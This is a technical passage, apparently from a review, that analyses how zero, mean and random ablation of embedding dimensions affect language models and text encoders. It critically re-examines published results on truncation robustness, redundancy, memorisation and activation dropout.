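Replacing values with zero can also make a model look more robust than other replacements do. In *Through the Looking Glass*, Oskin (2026) trained a model with the GPT-2 small architecture and identified a small set of feed-forward neurons and attention channels responsible for each prediction. He then either removed that set or kept it and replaced everything else.

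| Test | Zero | Mean | Resampled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the set: prediction changes | 81% | 74% | 75% |
| Keep only the set: prediction survives | 33% | 5% | 3% |

Oskin's explanation is that most of what the model writes at a position lowers the predicted token's logit. Zeroing everything outside the kept set removes these negative contributions, so the logit can be higher than in the intact model. *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026) also found that keep-only scores for attention heads varied more when the other heads were replaced with zeros than with means, and suggests that one possible reason is that zeroing removes interfering heads.

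Random ablation at p = 0.97 resembles a keep-only test, since only 3% of the dimensions keep their original values. The replacement value may therefore matter more at high ablation fractions than at low ones, and the curve could have a different shape when dimensions are replaced with zeros than when they are replaced with means.

### Which texts and positions the mean comes from

Mean ablation preserves whatever is constant across the reference texts. Miller and colleagues give an example using a tiny transformer that computes what proportion of the characters so far are x's. One connection carries only the position of each character, which is the same for every text. Resampling it changes nothing, and using its mean at each position would also change nothing. Zero ablation destroys the position information, so the connection counts as necessary under zero ablation but not under the other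 two replacements.

*Thinking Sparks!* (2025) uses zero ablation on attention heads because it removes both the mean and the variation around it, and because the forms of mean ablation it tried often barely distinguished one group of heads from another. But a larger difference between groups under zero ablation could come from spoofing, in which the replacement value misleads later layers. The paper therefore treats its results only as evidence that the model needs the heads, and does not claim to measure their normal effect precisely.

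The number of reference texts also matters. If the mean comes from n independent texts, it differs from the true mean by about σ/√n, and the average squared displacement becomes

σ²(1 + 1/n)

The expected squared change in a dimension under mean ablation depends on how many reference texts are used to estimate the mean. It is 2σ² with one text, 1.14σ² with seven and 1.01σ² with 100, where σ² is the dimension's variance across texts. Resampling is in effect mean ablation with a single reference text, so its expected squared change is also 2σ².

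Experiments by Miller and colleagues fit this pattern. They studied a circuit, a set of components that supposedly explains how GPT-2 small completes sentences like the one about Mary and John. The circuit's faithfulness score is the percentage of the logit difference between the right and wrong names that remains after ablating everything else. The score rose steadily with the size of the reference set, and resampling gave lower scores than mean ablation. Ablating every token position, instead of only those outside the circuit, also lowered the score. Ablating connections instead of whole components raised it, in one case to a median well over 100%.

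If every reference text starts with "When", a separate mean for the first position equals that word's value, so mean ablation changes nothing there. Pooling all positions avoids this, and *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) pools them over 96 prompts. But pooling works badly for dimensions like one in LLaMA2-13B that has an extreme value only at the first token. If that dimension averages zero elsewhere, its mean over texts of 4,096 tokens is about −0.3. Mean ablation would then be almost identical to zero ablation at the first token, and probably just as destructive. With texts of ten tokens, the mean would be about −128, which is wrong for every position. Owen and colleagues avoided this problem by computing one mean for first tokens and another for all other tokens.

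The same difficulty arises whenever a dimension's values form two peaks. Pochinkov and colleagues show such a neuron in RoBERTa, with neither peak at zero. Suppose a dimension is −4 at half the positions and 4 at the other half. Its mean is 0, a value it never takes. If one later neuron computes max(0, x) and another computes max(0, −x), their outputs normally add up to 4. After mean ablation they add up to 0, which never happened in training. Setting the dimension to 4 everywhere avoids this, but it makes the positions that were at −4 look like the others.

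### From neurons and heads to embedding dimensions

Sun's and Owen's teams overwrote a few selected residual stream values. The other experiments ablated neurons, attention heads or parts of circuits, so their results don't apply directly to ablating random embedding dimensions. Ablating a head removes one addition to the residual stream, whereas overwriting a dimension erases every earlier addition to that dimension. Residual dimensions can have much larger means than attention neurons, so the small gap between zero and the mean in Mistral's attention neurons is weak evidence that zero is a safe replacement value in its residual stream.

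The distinction between deletion and spoofing carries over, as do the displacement formulas. But those formulas consider one dimension at a time, and a vector can be unnatural even if every value in it is ordinary. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, prove this for coordinates copied from one natural vector into another. If natural vectors fill a disc of radius 1, both (1, 0) and (0, 1) are natural. Copying the second coordinate of (0, 1) into (1, 0) gives (1, 1), which lies outside the disc. Only boxes aligned with the coordinate axes avoid this problem.

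Mean ablation would keep every point inside that disc. But in a space with thousands of dimensions, natural vectors may all have similar lengths, and mean ablation usually shortens them. Although each replacement value is normal on its own, it is unusual for thousands of dimensions to be exactly at their means at once. Normalisation restores the vector's scale but not the pattern of values that ablation removed.

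Grant and colleagues point out that an unnatural vector is harmless if its difference from natural vectors doesn't affect later computation, so measuring how unnatural it is may not show whether it is harmful. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (Liu and Chen, 2026) tested this by planting hidden pathways in four language models. The pathways were inactive on all the ordinary test prompts, but interventions meant to change an answer, such as from "he" to "she", could activate them. On this task, two common measures of distance from natural vectors were worse than chance at identifying which successful interventions depended on a planted pathway.

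Liu and Chen had more success with a test further downstream, in which they forced later neurons to stay within their normal ranges and measured how much of the intervention's effect disappeared. The test worked well when the hidden pathway pushed individual neurons outside those ranges, but was less reliable when only the combination of values was unusual. A similar test could help interpret random ablation. If restricting later neurons to their normal ranges repaired much of the damage, the repaired part probably came from the unnatural input rather than from lost information.

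## Removing dimensions from the final representation

Removing dimensions from the final representation affects only the readout, so the results are easier to interpret than those of ablations inside the network, where an unnatural vector can disrupt later layers. Researchers can also delete entries outright.

Search engines commonly compare a query vector q with a document vector d by cosine similarity:

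cos(q, d) = Σqᵢdᵢ / (√Σqᵢ² × √Σdᵢ²)

Deleting a dimension removes its term from all three sums. Setting it to zero in both vectors has the same effect, so truncation and zero ablation are equivalent for this readout.

### Six text encoders

Text encoders are language models trained to give similar vectors to texts with related meanings. In *Randomly Removing 50% of Dimensions in Text Embeddings has Minimal Impact*, Takeshita, Takeshita and colleagues (2025) truncated the vectors of six encoders with 17 million to 7 billion parameters and 384 to 4,096 embedding dimensions. They tested the truncated vectors on 14 retrieval datasets from the BEIR benchmark and 12 classification datasets from the MTEB benchmark.

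In a retrieval task, the encoder turns a query and a collection of documents into vectors, and the documents closest to the query come first. The score, nDCG@10, depends on how high the relevant documents rank in the first ten results. A query with one relevant document scores 1 if that document comes first, 0.5 if it comes third and 0 if it is outside the top ten. In a classification task, MTEB trains a new logistic regression classifier on the vectors, for example to recognise toxic comments.

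The researchers deleted either the last K% of the dimensions or a random K%, with ten random masks for each size. When they deleted the last dimensions, five of the six encoders kept at least 80% of their retrieval and classification scores until about 80% of the vector was gone. The largest encoder, E5-Mistral, kept 90% with a tenth of its dimensions. Random deletion produced very similar curves. The table shows relative performance, in percent, after halving the vector.

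| Encoder (dimensions) | Retrieval, random half | Retrieval, PCA | Classification, random half | Classification, PCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPNet (768) | 97.7 | 99.4 | 96.6 | 99.6 |
| Contriever (768) | 87.3 | 77.3 | 95.4 | 98.5 |
| E5-large (1,024) | 95.9 | 90.6 | 97.7 | 99.8 |
| E5-Mistral (4,096) | 99.6 | 100.6 | 98.2 | 100.4 |
| Paraphrase-MiniLM (384) | 94.6 | 99.3 | 97.4 | 99.5 |
| Sentence-T5 (768) | 95.9 | 100.2 | 97.8 | 99.9 |

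According to the abstract, removing half the dimensions reduces performance by less than 10%. That is true on average, but Contriever loses 12.7% on retrieval. E5-Mistral's retrieval scores come from NanoBEIR, a smaller version of the benchmark, because the full one would have taken too much computation. They therefore aren't strictly comparable with the other models' scores.

Principal component analysis (PCA) rotates the vectors onto new axes ordered by how much the data vary along them. The researchers kept the first half of those axes. PCA beat random deletion by one to five percentage points in ten of the twelve comparisons, but did worse on retrieval with Contriever and E5-large. The researchers had fitted it to 20,000 sentences from a different kind of dataset, so the axes may have been poorly suited to those encoders' vectors for search queries and documents.

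The scores varied little between the ten masks, and Takeshita and colleagues conclude that the choice of dimensions hardly matters. A small spread in an average over many queries is weak evidence for this, as in the earlier example of 1,000 facts. The level of the scores is better evidence, because if each query depended on one dimension, deleting a random half of the dimensions would lose about half of the queries, and the encoders lost far less. The researchers also compared the document rankings for each query before and after deleting the last half of the vector, and the rank correlation was above 0.8 for all six encoders.

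### Why retrieval suffers more than classification

Tsukagoshi and Sasano (2025), in *Redundancy, Isotropy, and Intrinsic Dimensionality of Prompt-based Text Embeddings*, removed many more dimensions. Most of their experiments kept the first dimensions of the vector, but for gte-Qwen2, an encoder with 7.6 billion parameters and 3,584 dimensions, they also kept a random selection. The table shows the results for these random selections. The last column, which is not from their paper, gives the typical error in a cosine similarity of 0.8 when it is computed from k random dimensions instead of all 3,584, assuming that the entries follow a bell-shaped distribution around zero. The formula is (1 − 0.8²)/√k × √(1 − k/3,584).

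| Dimensions kept | Classification | Clustering | Retrieval | Sentence similarity | Typical error in cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 85.4 | 55.3 | 5.0 | 63.5 | 0.13 |
| 64 | 86.8 | 67.1 | 55.0 | 80.0 | 0.04 |
| 256 | 87.3 | 67.9 | 65.5 | 83.2 | 0.02 |
| 1,024 | 87.2 | 68.3 | 68.3 | 84.6 | 0.01 |
| 3,584 (all) | 87.2 | 68.4 | 69.2 | 84.8 | 0 |

With eight dimensions left, classification keeps 98% of its score, while retrieval keeps only 7%. The retrieval task is hard because each query comes with 250 documents chosen to be easily confused with the right one. If the similarities of the best candidates differ by a few hundredths, an error of 0.13 scrambles their order, but an error of 0.01 rarely does. Clustering only requires the vectors to fall into the right groups, and the sentence similarity task requires their cosines to rank pairs of sentences in roughly the same order as human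 ratings.

Classification is easier in two ways. Four of the five classification tasks have only two classes, such as positive and negative reviews, and two random dimensions were enough for an average score of 72.9. The benchmark also trains a new classifier on the remaining dimensions, so the classifier can adapt to the loss, whereas cosine similarity has no weights to adjust. The classification scores therefore measure how much class information can be recovered from the remaining dimensions. They are weak evidence of how well a classifier trained on the full vector would perform after dimensions were removed.

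*When Is 0.1% Enough?* (2026) found the same difference between tasks. gte-Qwen2's scores for classification, clustering and sentence similarity stayed nearly flat down to 256 dimensions, but its retrieval score had already fallen at 1,024. The study also tested reducing both the number of dimensions and the bits per number. When this shrank the vectors to 0.01% of their original storage, all five encoders lost more than half of their retrieval scores.

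Encoders can tolerate truncation without being trained for it. Matryoshka representation learning trains the first part of a vector to work on its own. But Takeshita et al. (2026), in *To MRL or not to MRL*, found that truncated vectors from ordinary encoders were competitive with those from Matryoshka-trained encoders, and often better, except when at least 80% of the vector was removed. Tsukagoshi and Sasano also found that keeping random dimensions instead of the first ones did not materially change their results.

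### Three explanations that Takeshita and colleagues reject

Takeshita and colleagues found evidence against the simplest explanation for why truncation does little harm, which is that encoders leave much of their space unused. Vectors from neural networks often crowd into a narrow cone, a property called anisotropy, which leaves many directions almost unused. The researchers trained encoders from two older language models, BERT and T5, and saved copies along the way. The training pulls related sentences together and pushes unrelated ones apart, so the vectors gradually spread out. If unused space made truncation harmless, halving the vectors should have damaged the later copies more. It did not, and relative performance stayed within a few percentage points throughout.

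They used IsoScore to measure how evenly the vectors filled the space. The score is close to 0 when the variation is concentrated in a few directions and 1 when it is the same in all of them. The correlation between IsoScore and relative performance was −0.47 for T5 and 0.39 for BERT, and the opposite signs make a general relationship unlikely. But IsoScore only rose from about 0.07 to 0.08 during T5's training, and changed even less during BERT's. In Tsukagoshi and Sasano's measurements, IsoScore ranges from 0.005 to 0.44, depending on the encoder and the prompt. The experiment therefore rules out an effect of small changes in anisotropy, but doesn't show whether large differences matter.

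The researchers used the same saved copies to test whether the dimensions duplicate one another. Training reduced the average correlation between pairs of dimensions, but that average had no consistent relationship with robustness either. Its correlation with robustness was 0.45 for T5 and −0.30 for BERT.

This measure can miss redundancy that involves more than two dimensions. Suppose 1,000 dimensions are random mixtures of 40 independent numbers. The average absolute correlation between two of these dimensions is only about 0.13, yet any 40 of them are enough to calculate the other 960. The low averages for T5 (about 0.09) and BERT (about 0.07) therefore don't rule out a large amount of redundancy.

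The researchers also tested whether retrieval survives random removal because a few outlier dimensions determine the score, since a random mask would often spare most of them. They counted a dimension as an outlier if its value in the average query vector was more than three standard deviations from the rest, and found between 1 and 32 outliers per encoder. Removing the outliers made no more difference than removing the same number of other dimensions, except in E5-Mistral, where retrieval scored 0.651 without the 32 outliers and 0.626 without 32 other dimensions. These outliers made retrieval slightly worse, so the surviving performance can't depend on them.

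### Degrading dimensions

Takeshita and colleagues then deleted each dimension separately and measured the score again. In every encoder, many of these deletions raised the average score. They call a dimension "degrading" if deleting it has this effect.

| Encoder | Share degrading retrieval | Share degrading classification |
|---|---|---|
| MPNet | 77% | 32% |
| Contriever | 65% | 52% |
| E5-large | 30% | 42% |
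| E5-Mistral | 65% | 47% |
| Paraphrase-MiniLM | 30% | 47% |
| Sentence-T5 | 27% | 36% |

These dimensions are spread evenly through the vector, so a random mask removes harmful dimensions along with helpful ones. According to the researchers, the two effects partly cancel out, which would explain why the score falls so little.

For any given query, many dimensions will work against the right document, because similarity scores are sums of the same kind as the margin in the earlier example. In that example, 46% of the 4,096 dimensions favoured the wrong token, although the margin as a whole was safe. Takeshita and colleagues make a stronger claim, that some dimensions do harm across many queries and that a better encoder would not have them.

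Deleting a single dimension has a tiny effect. For E5-large, the average classification score stayed between roughly 0.7140 and 0.7146 whichever of the 1,024 dimensions was deleted. Most retrieval scores changed by at most about one or two thousandths. In a hypothetical benchmark of 13 datasets with 50 queries each and one relevant document per query, moving that document from second place to first for a single query would raise the average score by about 0.0006. A few such swaps could decide whether a dimension counts as degrading.

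Near-ties can also make most dimensions look harmful. If the right document ranks just behind a wrong one, a small random change may put it ahead but can't worsen the order of the two. If it ranks just ahead, the change can only hurt. An encoder with more near misses than narrow wins on a benchmark would therefore improve under many different deletions, whatever those dimensions contain. This might be why MPNet has such different proportions of degrading dimensions on the two benchmarks.

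The researchers also removed increasing numbers of the degrading dimensions until none were left. For Sentence-T5, the retrieval score rose above that of the full vector, and for Contriever it fell more slowly than when they deleted the last dimensions. The score fell rapidly when they removed only the helpful dimensions. But they used NanoBEIR both to select the dimensions and to score the result, and they describe no separate data for the scoring. This favours their explanation even if no dimension is harmful in general. Suppose deleting each of 200 dimensions raises the score by 0.0002 because of the particular queries in the test. If the effects add up, removing all 200 raises the score by 0.04 on those queries but doesn't raise it on new ones.

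Dimensions that are harmful in general should degrade performance on many datasets. Takeshita and colleagues checked this on the 13 datasets in NanoBEIR. No dimension in any encoder degraded performance on all 13, but more than 20% of MPNet's dimensions degraded it on five, which they interpret as a sign that datasets share some degrading dimensions.

They don't say how much overlap to expect by chance, but it is easy to calculate (this calculation is not theirs). If each dimension had an independent probability of one half of degrading each dataset, 1 in 2¹³, or 1 in 8,192, would degrade all 13. The six encoders have 7,808 dimensions between them, so about one such dimension would be expected in total, and finding none is unremarkable. The share degrading exactly five datasets would be

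(13 choose 5) / 2¹³ = 1,287 / 8,192 ≈ 16%

This is a little less than MPNet's figure. But the probability should be below one half, since some deletions don't change a dataset's score. With a probability of 0.4, the share rises to 22%, so the overlap reported for MPNet is about what chance would produce. A convincing test would choose the degrading dimensions using some datasets and measure the effect of removing them on others.

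Differences between encoders don't support the explanation either. If degrading dimensions made random deletion harmless, encoders with a larger share of them should lose less performance. Contriever has one of the highest shares for retrieval and the highest for classification, but it is the least robust encoder on both. Across all six encoders, the correlation between the share of degrading dimensions and relative performance after 50% of dimensions are deleted is approximately zero for retrieval and −0.2 for classification. Six encoders are too few to rule out a moderate effect, and one of the two retrieval measurements comes from the smaller benchmark.

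E5-Mistral provides the best evidence that some dimensions are harmful. Nineteen of its dimensions had a harmful effect more than three standard deviations from the average, and 12 of these also had outlier values. The researchers identified its 32 outliers by value, so the gain from removing them can't be an artefact of selecting dimensions by score. They suspect that these outliers account for E5-Mistral's exceptional robustness. This is plausible, but it doesn't explain why the other five encoders are robust.

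### Redundancy

Tsukagoshi and Sasano attribute this robustness to redundancy. They estimated the vectors' intrinsic dimension, which is roughly how many numbers are needed to specify a vector's position among the others. They used TwoNN, which compares each vector's distances to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. If the vectors fill an n-dimensional region evenly, the median ratio of the second distance to the first is 2^(1/n), which is 2 on a line, 1.03 in 22 dimensions and 1.02 in 36.

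The researchers measured intrinsic dimension and IsoScore on 10,000 Wikipedia texts. Encoders such as gte-Qwen2 take an instruction along with the text, and the researchers used the instructions for each type of task. For gte-Qwen2, the intrinsic dimension was about 11 with clustering instructions, 22 with classification instructions, 32 to 36 for retrieval and 38 for sentence similarity. IsoScore was below 0.01 for classification and clustering but about 0.08 for the other tasks. The tasks on which truncation did little harm thus had vectors with a lower intrinsic dimension and a less even spread.

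A lower intrinsic dimension doesn't always go with greater robustness to truncation. In all five encoders with instructions or prefixes for each type of task, clustering had a lower intrinsic dimension than classification but was less robust to truncation. The newly trained classifier probably explains some of this difference. Comparing tasks can't separate how redundant the vectors are from how much precision each task needs.

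Comparing encoders on the same task avoids this problem. When Tsukagoshi and Sasano kept 128 dimensions for clustering, gte-Qwen2's score fell by about 0.8 points and E5-large's by about 13, even though a much larger share of gte-Qwen2's dimensions had been removed. E5-large's vectors had an intrinsic dimension of about 40. The two encoders differ in many other ways, but the result is in the direction we would expect if redundancy makes embeddings more robust to losing dimensions.

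An intrinsic dimension of 36 also makes the results for random masks unsurprising. If about 36 numbers largely determine a vector with 3,584 entries, and each of them affects entries throughout the vector, a few hundred random entries should be enough to identify the vector. Tsukagoshi and Sasano found that the estimated intrinsic dimension of gte-Qwen2's vectors stayed nearly constant until they had cut the vectors to about 128 entries. This explanation doesn't require any dimension to be harmful, and it has more support than the explanation based on degrading dimensions.

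Earlier research on image classifiers reached a similar conclusion. Nanda, Speicher and colleagues (2023), in *Diffused Redundancy in Pre-trained Representations*, took the final representations of 30 pre-trained vision models, kept random entries and trained a new linear classifier on them. They proposed that features are spread through the layer with so much repetition that many random subsets perform about as well as the whole. Their measure of this is

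DR = 1 − f/d

where d is the number of entries and f is the smallest number of random entries that keeps a chosen share of the original accuracy, on average over five random selections for each size. With a target of 90%, ResNet50, a network with 2,048 final entries, had a DR of 0.9 for CIFAR-10, which has ten classes of images. It could therefore lose 90% of its entries. For a set of flower photographs with 102 classes, the DR was only 0.2, so 80% of the entries had to stay.

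The vector's width also mattered. When Nanda and colleagues trained a version of ResNet50 with only eight final entries, it needed more than 90% of them to approach its full accuracy. But training with dropout made almost no difference at any strength from 0.1 to 0.8. Redundancy seems to appear in wide layers without any training for it, and the authors suggest it may be inevitable there.

They also compared random entries with random projections, in which each new number is a random mixture of all the entries. Random entries did significantly better. The two should do about equally well if the coordinates are arbitrary, so the coordinates of these vision models probably are not. When more than about 20% of the layer was kept, random entries did about as well as the same number of principal components.

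When Nanda and colleagues removed entries, accuracy fell mainly in a few classes, and the predictions became more uniform. A vector that keeps 95% of its average score may therefore have lost much of the information needed for certain categories. The studies of text encoders mostly report averages over datasets, which don't show losses in individual categories.

### Random controls in inference classifiers

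In another early study, *Interventional Probing in High Dimensions*, Rozanova, Valentino and colleagues (2023) examined five classifiers, based on BERT and RoBERTa, that judge whether one sentence follows from another. For example, "all dogs bark" implies "all poodles bark", but "some dogs bark" does not imply "some poodles bark". The researchers tested whether the classifiers used particular grammatical features. For comparison, they removed random directions from the final vector, and the readout stayed the same.

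Removing small numbers of random directions consistently had no effect on accuracy. This is expected from the averages in the second section, since a classifier with 1,024 dimensions that loses 10 random directions should keep about 99% of each score. Because this kind of control removes so little, its lack of effect is weak evidence of redundancy.

Rozanova and colleagues also tried keeping only a few random directions. Accuracy came close to that of the full vector with surprisingly few of them, but it varied widely depending on which ones they kept. With as few as three directions, a classifier could match its original accuracy or do arbitrarily worse. They therefore warn that a single random control can be misleading.

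These jumps make sense if the decision depends mainly on one direction that separates the two answers. Suppose the vector is +v for one answer and −v for the other, and the readout has weights w. After applying mask m, the readout's output is ±Σmᵢwᵢvᵢ, so every example is classified correctly if the sum is positive and incorrectly if it is negative. In retrieval, each query has its own direction, so a mask's effects on different queries average out and the overall score varies little from mask to mask.

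### Halving the final vector of a text generator

In their last experiment, Takeshita and colleagues tested two text-generating models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. They deleted either the first or the last half of the final representation, along with the matching half of the unembedding matrix. They didn't try random halves, so the results cover only two masks per model. For the encoders, it made little difference whether the deleted dimensions were random or contiguous, but that may not hold for these models.

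During text generation, some of the damage carries over to later tokens, because each token chosen from the truncated vector becomes part of the input for the next. The network before the readout is intact, but its input includes any mistakes already made.

| Model and test | Full vector | First half deleted | Last half deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, MMLU | 0.681 | 0.580 | 0.586 |
| Qwen, MMLU | 0.718 | 0.709 | 0.709 |
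| Llama, SQuAD 2.0 | 51.87 | 50.07 | 50.07 |
| Qwen, SQuAD 2.0 | 50.12 | 50.07 | 50.07 |
| Llama, GSM8K | 0.764 | 0.009 | 0.014 |
| Qwen, GSM8K | 0.766 | 0.045 | 0.011 |

MMLU consists of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, with four options each, so guessing scores 25%. Llama's relative performance of 0.85 therefore looks better than it is. Counting only the part of the score above guessing gives

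(0.580 − 0.25) / (0.681 − 0.25) = 0.77

or 0.78 when the last half is missing. Both are below the 80% that the researchers use as their mark of a well-preserved score. Qwen still keeps 98% after the correction. The experiment offers no explanation for this large difference between two models of similar size.

SQuAD 2.0 contains questions about short passages, including some that the passage doesn't answer. Relative performance is at least 96% in every case, but this may not mean that the models kept the ability to answer these questions. Two different models, each damaged in two different ways, scored exactly 50.07 in all four cases. In the dataset's public development set, 5,945 of the 11,873 questions (50.07%) are unanswerable, so a system that declared every question unanswerable would get the same score. The metric, "best exact", allows this because it uses whichever threshold for giving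 no answer produces the highest score.

If the researchers used this set, as is usual, 50.07 is a floor and the halved models showed no measurable skill at the task. The intact models showed little skill either, with Llama scoring 1.8 points above the floor and Qwen 0.05.

Takeshita and colleagues state that both models kept more than 80% of their performance on three of six tasks: MMLU, SQuAD 2.0 and HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible continuation of a text. The HellaSwag figures are identical to the MMLU figures for both models and both halves, and the figures for two other tests, COPA and DROP, are identical to each other. These are probably copying errors. That leaves MMLU as the only one of the three tasks with usable evidence of robustness, and even there Llama kept less than 80% of its performance once scores are corrected for guessing.

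On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems in words, both models lost almost everything. The model has to write out a solution over many tokens, and small errors can accumulate. Suppose that each token has an independent 2% chance of an error that spoils the answer. A solution of 150 tokens then succeeds with probability

0.98¹⁵⁰ ≈ 0.05

The relative performance in the four cases was between 1.2% and 5.9%. For solutions of this length, that would correspond to a fatal error at 2% to 3% of tokens. On a test that needs only one token, the same error rate would lower the score by 2% or 3%. A readout that is nearly intact at each step can therefore still fail at a task with many steps.

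Real errors are not independent, and a different token isn't always a mistake, since a solution can be worded in many ways. MMLU is also easier for a damaged readout because the right option only has to score higher than three others, while in a written solution the right token has to score higher than every other token in the vocabulary. The strict scoring used for GSM8K may have added to the losses by rejecting correct answers in an unexpected format. Giving the halved and intact models the same correct solution and comparing their top-ranked tokens at each position would separate these causes. If they agreed at 98% of positions, compounding alone could account for most of the collapse, but agreement at only 70% would mean that the readout itself had failed.

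## Random ablation inside the network

Takeshita and colleagues truncated only the final representation. Ablating dimensions of the residual stream also changes what later blocks compute, and those changes can increase the damage or partly undo it.

### The experiment step by step

Take Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers and 4,096 embedding dimensions. A full experiment would go as follows.

1. Run the intact model on reference texts and record the mean of every dimension after every layer, with a separate mean for the first token.
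2. Choose an ablation fraction and draw a mask. At p = 0.1, it ablates 410 dimensions.
3. Run the model on new texts. After one chosen layer, or after every layer, overwrite the ablated dimensions with that layer's means at every token position.
4. Compare the output with the intact model's, using perplexity, KL divergence and top-1 agreement.
5. Keep the mask in place and let the model continue a fixed set of prompts, always choosing the most likely token.
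6. Repeat with 20 masks at each of nine fractions from 0.1 to 0.9, and plot the average and spread of each measure against p.

Testing each layer separately and then all layers together takes 33 × 20 × 9 = 5,940 runs.

In step 5, the overwriting has to start with the first token of the prompt. Language models store some vectors from earlier tokens so that attention blocks can reuse them. If the overwriting starts later, the vectors already stored still contain the information that the mask should remove.

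In step 4, both models read the same text, so a wrong prediction at one token doesn't change the input for the next. In step 5, errors can accumulate, as they may have when the halved models attempted GSM8K. The researcher can measure text quality by the perplexity of the generated text under the intact model. But text that keeps repeating one phrase scores very well on this measure, so the researcher should also count repeated phrases.

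How robust a model looks can depend on the test. *GHOST* (2026) includes a baseline that randomly prunes Mamba2, a language model that keeps its memory of earlier text in a fixed-size hidden state. This pruning lowered accuracy only from 73.3% to 70.9% on PIQA, which has two options per question, but from 65.6% to 31.2% on LAMBADA. It also raised perplexity by 12% on 16-token texts and by 35% on 2,048-token texts. A sweep with short texts and two-option questions could therefore miss much of the damage.

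No one appears to have published a sweep of this kind for a recent language model, so the breaking point of such models is unknown. The closest evidence comes from two experiments on other parts of the network. Pochinkov and colleagues ablated random attention neurons in Mistral 7B, which kept most of its accuracy at p = 0.5 but little at p = 0.9. A 2026 study applied dropout to the output of every block in eight models.

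### Networks that memorise and networks that generalise

The best-known early experiments of this type used image classifiers. In *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) ablated units cumulatively in random order and plotted the accuracy. They mention an earlier study that used such curves to measure robustness, but wanted to know whether the curves also indicate how well a network generalises.

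The researchers tested a small network for handwritten digits, an 11-layer network for CIFAR-10 and a 50-layer network for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The units were single values in the digit network and feature maps in the other two. A feature map is the grid of values that one filter computes across an image. The researchers set units to zero in ten random orders. They ablated units in every layer of the digit network but only in the last three layers of the others.

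Some networks were trained with a share of the labels shuffled to force them to memorise. A network can learn to label a particular photograph of a cat "lorry" only by memorising it. All the networks started with nearly 100% accuracy on their training images, but those trained on shuffled labels lost accuracy significantly faster as the ablation fraction rose.

The contrast also appeared among networks trained without shuffled labels. Among 200 networks with the same architecture and the same CIFAR-10 training data, the five that generalised best withstood ablation better than the five that generalised worst. Across another 192 networks with various training settings, the area under the ablation curve had a rank correlation of 0.914 with accuracy on new images.

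Morcos and colleagues suggest that memorising takes up more of a network's capacity, so a random unit is more likely to matter. Alternatively, a network trained on arbitrary labels may have smaller margins between the right answer and the other answers, so the same loss of signal would change more answers even if the information were just as widely distributed. The accuracy curves are consistent with both explanations. If the contrast carries over to language models, passages that a model has memorised word for word should fail at lower ablation fractions than ordinary sentences, but this is a guess.

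In the CIFAR-10 networks, mean ablation did more damage than zero ablation, the opposite of most results for language models. The ReLU may explain this, because it makes many units exactly zero for most images. Suppose a unit is 10 for one image in ten and 0 for the rest. Zero ablation leaves the unit unchanged for nine images in ten, but mean ablation sets it to 1 for every image, as if each contained a trace of the feature. With hundreds of units ablated, these traces add up. Residual stream dimensions have no such floor at zero, so the result probably doesn't apply to them.

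Digit networks trained with dropout rates of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 lost almost no accuracy until the ablation fraction reached the dropout rate. Beyond that point, networks trained on random labels lost accuracy much faster than those trained on true labels. A memorising network can withstand dropout by storing copies of the same information in several units, but training does not encourage more copies than dropout makes necessary. With five copies, the chance of losing all of them is 0.2% if each unit is ablated with probability 0.3, and 17% if the probability is 0.7.

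Two follow-up studies found limits to what such curves can show. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) found that some units mattered a lot for particular classes but had little effect on overall accuracy. In *Detecting Memorization in ReLU Networks* (2018), networks that had not memorised were again more robust to random ablation than those that had, but they were less robust to the removal of their main principal components.

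### Dropout in eight recent models

Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues (2026), in *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations*, tested models with 8 to 36 billion parameters. They disturbed the activations only at the tokens of one sentence in the prompt. In every layer, they applied dropout to the outputs of the attention and feed-forward blocks before the model added them to the residual stream. As usual, they divided the surviving entries by 1 − p, where p is the dropout probability. In separate runs, they added Gaussian noise instead.

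To check that the models could still answer questions, the researchers showed them two sentences on different topics, such as animals and cities, and asked which was about animals. The second column of the table gives the highest dropout rate before accuracy fell below 95%. The third column, which is not from their paper, gives the typical size of the disturbance relative to the block output, √(p/(1 − p)). The last column gives the highest rate tested before dropout began to affect the models' answers in a second task, identifying the disturbed sentence.

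| Model | Comprehension holds up to p = | Disturbance relative to block output | No effect on identification up to p = |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.46 | 0.92 | 0.06 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.46 | 0.92 | 0.10 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0.52 | 1.04 | 0.10 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 0.52 | 1.04 | 0.012 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.54 | 1.08 | 0.18 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 0.66 | 1.39 | 0.26 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.68 | 1.46 | 0.14 |
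| Seed-OSS 36B | 0.86 | 2.48 | 0.36 |

The second column shows that most of these models still answered correctly when the disturbance was larger than the signal in each block's output. But the question is easy, and a model could answer it by elimination, since if the intact sentence is about cities, the other must be about animals. Dropout on block outputs also leaves the token embeddings untouched, so the stream still contains the disturbed words themselves at every layer.

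Questions about a single sentence are better evidence because models can't answer them by elimination. When Fornasiere and colleagues asked whether the sentence was in English, for example, most models gave the correct "yes" only slightly less often near the top of their range. This suggests that some information survives, but recognising a language takes very little of it. The researchers also scored only single-token answers, so the results don't show whether the models could still write coherent text.

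In the identification task, the researchers showed each model the same sentence twice and disturbed one copy. Once the disturbance was strong enough, every model identified the disturbed copy with at least about 80% accuracy, and most reached 100%. Most also reached 90% with sentences of only three tokens. A general tendency to choose disturbed sentences can't explain these results, because it would have ruined the comprehension scores.

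Llama's answers in this task began to change at dropout rates just above 0.06, though its comprehension still held at 0.46. A model can therefore answer correctly even when dropout has measurably affected its computation.

Perplexity may not reveal the effect either. In most models, disturbing the second copy made its words more probable, perhaps because the prompt had included advance notice of a disturbance. The intact first copy also makes the second easy to predict. A random ablation sweep should therefore avoid texts with repeated passages.

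Naming the type of disturbance was much harder for the models. Accuracy rose steadily with the strength of both dropout and noise only for Qwen3 32B and Qwen3.8 27B. When the researchers called the options "masking" and "jitter", Qwen3 32B recognised noise in up to 86.7% of cases.

### Why dropout is gentler than a fixed mask of means

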